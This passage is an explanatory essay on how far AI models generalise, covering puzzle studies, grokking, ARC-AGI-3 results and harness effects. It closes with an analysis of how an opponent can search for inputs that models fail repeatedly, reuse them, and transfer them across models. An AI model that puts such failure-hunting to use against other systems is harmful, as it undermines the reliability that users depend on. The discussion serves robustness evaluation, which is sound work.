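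The models given pictures did worst, but they only wrote descriptions, and models that wrote descriptions also failed when given the map as coordinates. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model could plan from a picture if it restated the coordinates as it went.

Even the better versions had not fully learned the rule. On some maps, every shortest path uses all four directions, so the player has to move away from the treasure at least once. The A* version solved 52% of these maps at training sizes and 17% at larger sizes. When the shortest path needed at least eight turns, it solved 10% and 1% respectively. A program running A* would solve all of these maps, so the model had learned to write something like an A* search but not to carry it out reliably. Adding 1,000 training maps that required all four directions raised its success rate on the larger four-direction maps from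 17% to 55%.

These scores show what one older model learned from 1,000 examples, and they don't reliably predict what newer models can do. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved 46% of the small maps without fine-tuning. A two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 2026, also without fine-tuning, solved 98% of them from coordinates and 78% of the larger maps with long distances. The four-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse despite its size, solving 47% of the small maps and 26% of the larger ones.

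### A puzzle one move from solved

Researchers can also leave out a region by accident. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token of these solutions. Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 tokens, one for each tile and one for the empty square, followed by the number of the tile that moves at each step and a full stop once the puzzle was solved.

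The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards (99.9%), 2,996 of them with exactly the program's moves and two by another route. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion (16!/2) solvable boards and training included only about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to output the full stop. It assigned probabilities above 97% to its first wrong moves.

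This is because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting boards would probably contain none. The first test missed the problem because its sample of 3,000 random boards had only about a one in 1,000 chance of including such a board.

The failure is odd because every training solution passes through a board one move from solved, so the model had plenty of practice at finishing. But it had always produced the last move after a long series of others, never straight after the 16 tokens of the starting board. Its skill seems to depend partly on the move's position in the sequence, whereas a general rule would depend only on the state of the board.

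The model learned something general, because it correctly carries out a procedure of many steps on trillions of boards it has never encountered, which recall alone could not explain. But the procedure works only over a limited range, which stops short of the boards that people find easiest.

### An algorithm inside a network

Researchers can sometimes examine the network itself to find out what it learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126.

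There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the other pairs, as a memorising network would. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network gets its answers. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

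cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding angles goes round a circle, which is exactly what modular addition needs. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by

score(c) = the sum over k of cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, each angle is a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1, the highest possible value. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single one may barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998. With the network's five values, weighted equally, 13 scores 5 and 12 scores about −2.

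To test this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, and performance fell to chance. When they instead removed all the others, performance improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way, and it shows that a network trained to predict answers can learn a rule.

The result is limited to a one-layer network trained on one task. Held-out accuracy never rose without weight decay or a similar training method. Weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, which favours compact solutions. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more mechanisms, which are also larger.

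### An old argument about new items

Researchers disputed whether neural networks can learn rules long before they could inspect one in this way. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". This follows if a mind builds sentences from parts according to rules, because both sentences have the same parts and structure. But a neural network could learn to handle one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might handle both, or might even implement a system of symbols and rules, but they objected that its being a network would not explain why systematic thought is so universal.

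The psychologist Gary Marcus turned this into a test in 1998. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, and all its examples are even, so that the last digit is always 0. People shown a few such examples would copy 1111 as 1111. The networks that Marcus tested tended to give 1110. The cause is in the standard training method, which changes the weight on an input in proportion to the size of that input:

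change in weight ∝ error × input

If the last input is always 0 during training, its weights never change, so the network learns nothing about what to do when that input is 1. What it learned about copying the other digits doesn't carry over, because those digits have their own weights.

Nanda and colleagues' network is not a counterexample to this argument. The researchers held out pairs of numbers, but every number still appeared in many training pairs. The network has a separate input for each number, so if they had held out every pair containing 71, it could not have learned where on the circle 71 belongs.

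In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Each exercise included a few examples, which might show that "dax" means a red circle and that "fep" means doing something three times. The network then had to work out that "dax fep" means three red circles. Memorising meanings didn't help, so it had to infer them from the examples and combine them. On new languages, it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. But it still failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing longer outputs than in training.

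I think both sides are partly right. Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary network can become systematic when its training rewards systematic behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's narrower point, that a network's design doesn't guarantee this, is still correct. So is Marcus's explanation of the even-number result, though his problem affects current models less than it affected his networks, because a new word or object usually consists of familiar tokens or patches.

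### School mathematics with the details changed

People who doubted that language models learn rules had plenty of evidence from early models. In early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, Nouha Dziri's team asked GPT-4 to multiply. It was right 59% of the time with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit numbers, although the method taught in school is the same for both.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions from each. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of the versions with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them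 were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
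| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The results for small models fit this hypothesis well, but those for o1-preview don't. It was the newest model in the comparison and one of the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length. Adding two clauses to the original questions lowered its score by only two points. The irrelevant remarks did mislead it, but school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis matter.

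The effect of changing only names and numbers is also uncertain. The score of a model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about three points between sets of 100 questions, which is as large as many of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that critics prefer. This dispute doesn't affect the larger drops seen when questions are made harder or irrelevant remarks are added. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the study is now mainly evidence of how models failed then and how quickly the strongest were improving.

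### Whether written reasoning is a "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE became NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, so APPLE became PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row gives four possible combinations. The researchers trained the models on three of these, with the intermediate step written out, and tested them on the fourth. The models got 100% of examples exactly right on the familiar combinations, but only 0.01% on the new one.

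Zhao and colleagues called written reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They supported this with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss on an example, then, apart from a small term for sampling error,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × (distance between the distributions)

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A held-out region has no overlap with the training data, so the theorem limits the loss there to 2B, twice the worst possible loss. As with Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a bound this high is no reason to expect failure.

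A later experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,333 chains of three or five steps and also tested it on longer chains. Each step was one of five operations, such as reversing a sequence of symbols or removing duplicates. When the model wrote out each step, it solved 97.9% of the five-step problems, 94.0% of the seven-step problems and 90.4% of the nine-step problems. When it had to answer directly, it solved 5.7% of the nine-step problems.

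Liang and colleagues argue that written steps let the model use one skill over and over. If the model has learned each single step, a new combination of steps requires nothing new. They proved a bound on the final loss that grows with the sum of the losses on the separate steps. A simpler version of the idea is that if step i goes wrong with probability p_i, then

probability of any mistake in T steps ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

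With a 1% error rate per step, a nine-step answer is wrong at most 9% of the time, which is close to the measured rate.

The variety of the training data is the most likely reason one set of models failed completely and another did so well. Zhao and colleagues' models had only two operations and three combinations to learn from, so little in the data showed that operations can be combined freely. This fits Uselis and colleagues' finding that image networks handled new combinations of properties only after training on many others. The content of the written steps also matters. When Liang and colleagues stopped their model from restating the full problem at each step, average accuracy on seven-step chains with less familiar combinations fell from 85% to 68%. Starting with a pretrained model probably helped too, but it can't be the full explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures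 when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B.

Other work also counts against the view that step-by-step reasoning is generally a "mirage". In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps solved problems that needed up to eleven. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats learning with written steps as possible even when the test inputs have no overlap with the training inputs. But success still depends on the training data, and Zhao and colleagues' result is a fair warning about models trained on too few combinations.

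### What failures and successes leave open

A model can fail in a held-out region even though it has learned the rule. Nanda and colleagues found that their network's algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that "noise" from the memorised answers was hampering the general algorithm. Accuracy rose only when weight decay removed the memorised part. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised the answers, even though most of the algorithm had already formed.

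A model that makes errors in applying a rule can also look as if it never learned the rule. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 60% of 50-step problems, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Such errors may account for part of the loss on FrozenLake maps with many turns. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote correct intermediate steps for the new combination and then gave the wrong answer. A tiny amount of data from the new combination, about 0.015%, repaired most of the failure, which suggests that the models already had much of the skill.

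Training examples may fit more than one rule. If a network is trained to copy only even binary numbers, "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, which is 0" fit the examples equally well. A network that answers 1110 when given 1111 has followed the second rule, though the researchers intended the first. Ordinary photographs of dogs also fit more than one rule for recognising a dog.

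Success is just as hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them in the other, every answer was right but every written chain of steps was wrong. The models had followed the order from training, which gave the right answers only because the order doesn't affect the result. On FrozenLake, the version that received coordinates and wrote no reasoning solved 60% of the larger maps, but its accuracy dropped to 7% when the treasure was far away, so the 60% overstates how well it generalised.

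Even perfect accuracy doesn't show which rule a network has learned. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two different algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", that researchers found in networks that had learned modular addition. Both give the right sums, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining the network.

A held-out test is more convincing when the researchers vary several things separately, as the FrozenLake study did with size, distance and turns, and when they check the model's steps as well as its answers. Modular addition is unusually easy to check because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could test them all. Nobody can do that for photographs of dogs, so a model that counts legs correctly on every picture in a test may still fail on a kind of picture the test didn't include.

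## How current models handle tasks they have never met

Only the companies that train the leading models can hold back training data, so outsiders have to invent new tasks to test these models. The best-known tests are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet started and the non-profit ARC Prize now runs. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, when it came out in March 2026. By late November several scored above 97%. Models can clearly learn some unfamiliar tasks now, but it is less clear how much of the rise came from better reasoning, training on similar games, or the software around the models.

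### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In 2019, Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can buy it for any fixed task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may be unable to learn noughts and crosses. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is a ratio:

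intelligence ∝ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the test situations are unlike those the system practised on. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. If intelligence is measured by how efficiently a system learns from practice, the first is far more intelligent.

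ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring "skill acquisition efficiency". The tasks require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so the broad knowledge a model gains from training on the web helps little. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The puzzle provides all the information the solver needs, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover that information by acting.

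### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has several levels. The player gets no rules or stated goal, only a new frame after each action. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps others hidden for official scoring.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. At the launch, the score for a completed level was

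(baseline actions / model's actions)²

up to a cap, so a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline earned 25%, and one that took ten times as many earned 1%. A total below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed fewer than 1% of the levels. People have solved every game, but the typical person is well short of a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

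Claude Opus 4.6 had the best early result, 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 attempts by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, the model correctly noticed what an action did but built a false theory of the whole game around it. In other attempts, a model dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one.

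Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. The table draws mainly on ARC Prize's *Results* and on Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and gives scores in per cent. (The results list doesn't label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its figures for comparable models are the adapter ones.)

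| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But progress is uneven across developers. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October.

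Smaller systems that anyone can download also improved. ARC Prize's annual competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. The winning score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in the December 2026 results, achieved by Yi-Chia Chen's entry. The Tufa Labs team won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

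### How a model works out an unfamiliar game

Test-time adaptation means learning about a new task while doing it. A system can do this by updating its weights, but the successful game-playing systems mostly rely on experiments, notes and programs.

Suppose a game opens with a small blue block, some grey walls, a green square and a yellow bar along one edge. The model first explores by pressing each key once and comparing the frames before and after. One key moves the block up four cells and shortens the bar by one cell, and the other three move the block in the other directions.

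The model then forms hypotheses: the keys move the block, the bar counts the remaining moves, and the green square is the goal. It can write the first two as rules:

up key: (row, column) → (row − 4, column), unless a wall is in the way
any key: bar length → bar length − 1

These rules predict the next frame exactly, so every further move also tests them. If the block reaches the green square and turns green but the level doesn't end, the hypothesis about the goal is wrong. Perhaps the block has to match the colour of a door somewhere else. The model then revises its rules and tests the new ones.

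Once the rules predict the frames correctly, the model can use them to plan without playing the game. A block that moves four cells at a time can be in only 16 × 16 = 256 places. If it can also have three colours, there are 768 situations to consider, and a standard search program can find the shortest route through them almost instantly. This is much faster than trying every sequence of 20 moves, since four keys allow 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, of them. The search uses no game actions, which is a large advantage in a test that counts them.

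ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra represent a game's mechanics as logical rules and invent its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. The shorthand resembles the format that worked best in the FrozenLake experiments, in which the model restated where everything was after each move.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics processor for ARC-AGI-3. The agent tests each hypothesis with a short batch of actions, so a wrong hypothesis wastes few actions and it is easier to see which action produced a surprising result. It then records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up and a new one begins. Without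 a list of rejected hypotheses, a model might test the same wrong idea again.

For ARC-AGI-2, several of Frieder's agents work separately, each writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On the competition's public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. It did not train any weights on the test games, so anything it learned about a game was in its context and files.

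A program helps only if its rules are right, and the model still has to produce those rules. The spring models show how this can go wrong. In the example, a model could correctly infer that the green square changes the block's colour, wrongly infer that the aim is to collect green squares, and then plan perfectly for that goal.

### How much of the work the harness does

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, with only its past moves and brief notes to go on. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for

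175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42 frames

at most. The result of an early experiment could disappear before the model needed it.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses one standard harness with no provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

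Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's high score was due to the harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum effort. This suggests that the continuous record of play matters more than long deliberation before each move.

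But the title overstates the case. In the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, and switching to the adapter then added 37. When OpenAI gave Sol a similar adapter, it scored only 38.3%, even though the public games seem slightly easier for it than the hidden ones. The model accounts for a large part of the gain with either harness.

The best evidence that the harness matters comes from Claude Opus 5. It scored 30% in the standard harness, but NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% with the same model in its agent system, AVO, and Strands Agents reported 99.95% with a different agent system. Opus 5 was evidently capable of much more than 30%. These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar games if the developers used the 25 public games, as OpenAI did, because a developer can keep adjusting a harness until it works on known games.

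More software isn't always better. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning notebook from an earlier stage of the 2026 competition got its best score with all of its extra software switched off.

A harness that only preserves memory contains no knowledge of any game, so the model still has to learn each game's rules from its own experiments. A person would also play worse if they forgot their plan after every move. The loss of memory therefore explains why the standard scores were so low. A harness with built-in exploration strategies may do part of the reasoning for the model, in which case the score measures the whole system.

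### Wider coverage or general reasoning

The other sceptical explanation is that models have now been trained on tasks like those in the test. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues judged in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reason well only where their training has supplied the relevant knowledge. After March, anyone could play the 25 public games, and a developer could have generated thousands of similar ones and rewarded its model for winning. Outsiders can't tell how much of this developers did.

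Some evidence suggests that practice with the format helps. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is tiny by current standards, so its score can hardly come from broad knowledge of the world. In each competition, one of Frieder's selected submissions also used weights adjusted by reinforcement learning.

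Skill at one kind of puzzle is also a poor guide to skill at another. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains some of that gap, but even 38.3% is far below 92.5%. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If these models had a fully general ability to discover rules, switching from static grids to grids that respond to actions should have lowered their scores much less.

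Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. Case and Danger built a system with no neural network, which searches for short programs that fit the examples. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The system had no training data, although its human designers supplied basic concepts for it to search with. Its score is far below the best, but it shows that searching for rules can solve some of these puzzles without learning from millions of examples.

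The hidden games are stronger evidence. Training on similar games might teach a model that coloured bars often count moves, but the model still has to find out during play what the green square does in a game it has never seen. The hidden games also seem to differ from the public ones in ways that affect scores, since one competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

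The most plausible account combines training coverage with general reasoning. Training has probably given the strongest models a lot of practice at finding rules, and they now reliably find rules that are new to them. Their rule-finding may still have limits like those of Lake and Baroni's network, which failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised. Near-perfect scores on hidden games are strong evidence against pure pattern prediction as the explanation for this family of games, but much weaker evidence about tasks of a different form.

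OpenAI cites one test outside the family, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the web has plenty of advice about the original. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones.

### Proofs that nobody had written

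A model that solves an open mathematics problem can't be recalling the answer, because no correct solution is in its training data.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture says that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof also covers the generalised version of the hypothesis, and a separate proof of that version, produced without AI, appeared the same day.

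These results rule out the simplest form of the objection that models only repeat their training data. They fit well with Liang and colleagues' finding that a model can solve longer problems than it trained on by reusing familiar steps. Even a very original proof consists mostly of definitions, known theorems and standard manipulations. It can combine these in a way that is far from anything in the training data, even though most of them appear there individually.

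Writing a new proof means producing a novel output, which is different from handling a novel input. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the most discussed statements in mathematics, and a model's training data contains many pages about it. An unfamiliar game or a picture of a five-legged dog, however, is an improbable input. Sol, for example, solved a famous open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games that untrained people can play.

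Mathematicians can also check a proof, so failed attempts do little harm. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Someone who asks a model once what is in a photograph has only a 1% chance of getting a correct answer, or whatever the model's success rate is for that picture, and may be unable to check the answer.

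### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of human-level general intelligence. It describes the benchmark as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic games that have fixed goals.

For questions about images, the test's most important omission is perception. The models receive each frame as text that gives the exact colour of every cell, so the test bypasses the vision encoder and any trouble it has with shapes or small details. A model can therefore master these games and still miscount a rabbit's ears in a picture. If a model instead read the cells from a camera picture and got 99.9% of them right, it would still misread about four of the 4,096 cells in every frame, and each mistake could look like evidence of a new rule.

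Determinism also makes learning easier. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one clear counterexample is enough to reject a rule. When a real robot's gripper slips, the cause may be a wrong rule, a wet object or bad luck, and finding out which takes repeated trials.

The games are also turn-based, so a model can deliberate for minutes before a move without losing points, whereas a driving system may have less than a second to interpret something strange on the road. Exploration requires a setting where mistakes do little harm. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong guess means taking a few extra actions, but a system that reads a medical scan or approves a payment often has to be right on its only attempt.

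Finally, nothing in the games works against the player. The designers fixed the rules before any model played, and the rules don't change as a model learns them. An opponent, however, could watch which hypotheses a model forms and arrange the next frame to confirm a wrong one.

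## What an opponent gains by choosing the input

An opponent can try many inputs, keep the ones a model gets wrong and send those again, instead of waiting for a difficult input to turn up by chance. Ordinary users mostly care about a model's average failure rate. Its failure rate on the worst inputs an opponent can find can be much higher, even for a system that outperforms every human.

### Average error and worst-case error

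Let err(x) be the probability that a model answers input x wrongly, and p(x) the probability that x is the next input to arrive in ordinary use. Then

average error = the sum over x of p(x) × err(x)
worst-case error = the largest err(x) among the inputs an opponent could send

An extremely rare picture has almost no effect on the average error, but it can determine the worst-case error by itself.

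Take a model with an average error of 2%. If someone asks it about 50 unrelated photographs and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An ordinary user will therefore probably run into a failure fairly soon, but their next photograph still has only a 2% chance of failing. An opponent can reuse the photograph that failed. If that photograph fails every time, an opponent who makes 1,000 uploads will need about 50 of them to find it and will then get about 950 wrong answers, compared with about 20 for an ordinary user who makes the same number of uploads.

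An opponent benefits from reusing an input that the model got wrong only if the model tends to get it wrong again. A model's answers are partly random, so an average error of 2% could mean that the model gets every photograph wrong on one try in 50, in which case reusing one that failed gains the opponent nothing. It could also mean that the model always gets the same one photograph in 50 wrong, and an opponent who finds such a photograph can keep using it. Asking the same question about each photograph several times would distinguish the two cases.

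If failures do repeat, greater accuracy gives less protection against an opponent than one might expect. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.02% means that ordinary users see one-hundredth as many errors. An opponent who tries pictures at random would need about 5,000 tries on average to find a failure, instead of 50. At one cent per try, that search would cost $50, and the opponent could then reuse the picture without paying for another search.

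### An exam made of questions that models had failed

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether models fail repeatedly on the same simple questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. More than half of the prompts include a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

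The researchers gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without tools. If a model got c of the six tries right, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is

(c choose 4) / (6 choose 4)

One wrong answer in six lowers this measure from 100% to 5/15, or 33%, and two wrong answers lower it to 1/15, or about 7%. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in 16 tries.

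The table shows the results for the top five models, in per cent. The last column is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power, which is what the family score would be if every try failed independently with the same probability.

| Model | One try | Four tries on one prompt, all correct | 16 tries across a family, all correct | 16 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
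| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |

The five models averaged 85.8% on whole families, compared with about 60% if their failures had been independent. The average was higher because the failures clustered on fewer prompts, so the same number of wrong answers left more families with none.

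Consistency is good for someone who needs 16 correct answers in a row, but it also helps an opponent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were independent, it would get at least one of four tries right on practically every prompt. The actual figure was 97.9%, hardly more than its 97.8% on single tries. The other 2.1% is about 11 of the 544 prompts, which the model got wrong nearly every time. An opponent who knew these prompts could make one of the most accurate models available fail almost at will. Asking the model again would barely help, because even a perfect judge picking the best of four answers would raise its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

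Other models fail less predictably. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six tries. The rest came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, so an opponent using them would succeed only some of the time.

### Failures that models share

A model that fails one prompt usually gets the closely related ones right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of prompts correctly four times out of four. If the four prompts in a family failed independently, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Across the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failed prompt.

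An opponent therefore has to find a particular picture that the model gets wrong, because a model that is bad at counting overlapping keys may still count them correctly in some photographs. But the same result means that a slightly different version of a picture the model gets right may make it fail.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failed tries. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, which produced 78 failed tries out of 108. The other three prompts together produced 11 out of 324.

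If models share failures, an opponent can develop an attack on one model and use it successfully against another, which is called transfer. Shared failures also make a second model less useful for checking the first model's answers.

Some of the agreement could come from flaws in the questions. People attempted only the seed prompts, so nobody measured how well people do on the variant that defeated 15 models. The researchers audited the variants for ambiguity and wrong reference answers, and removed whole families that had serious problems. Flawed questions therefore probably don't explain most of the agreement, though they could explain a few extreme cases.

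Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a well-known version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, much as models say a five-legged dog has four legs. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, but a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

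Longer reasoning barely helped Gemini 4 Carbon with pictures. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks, compared with an increase from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. An opponent who can choose the kind of question as well as the input would do best to ask about a picture.

### Why these are not everyday failure rates

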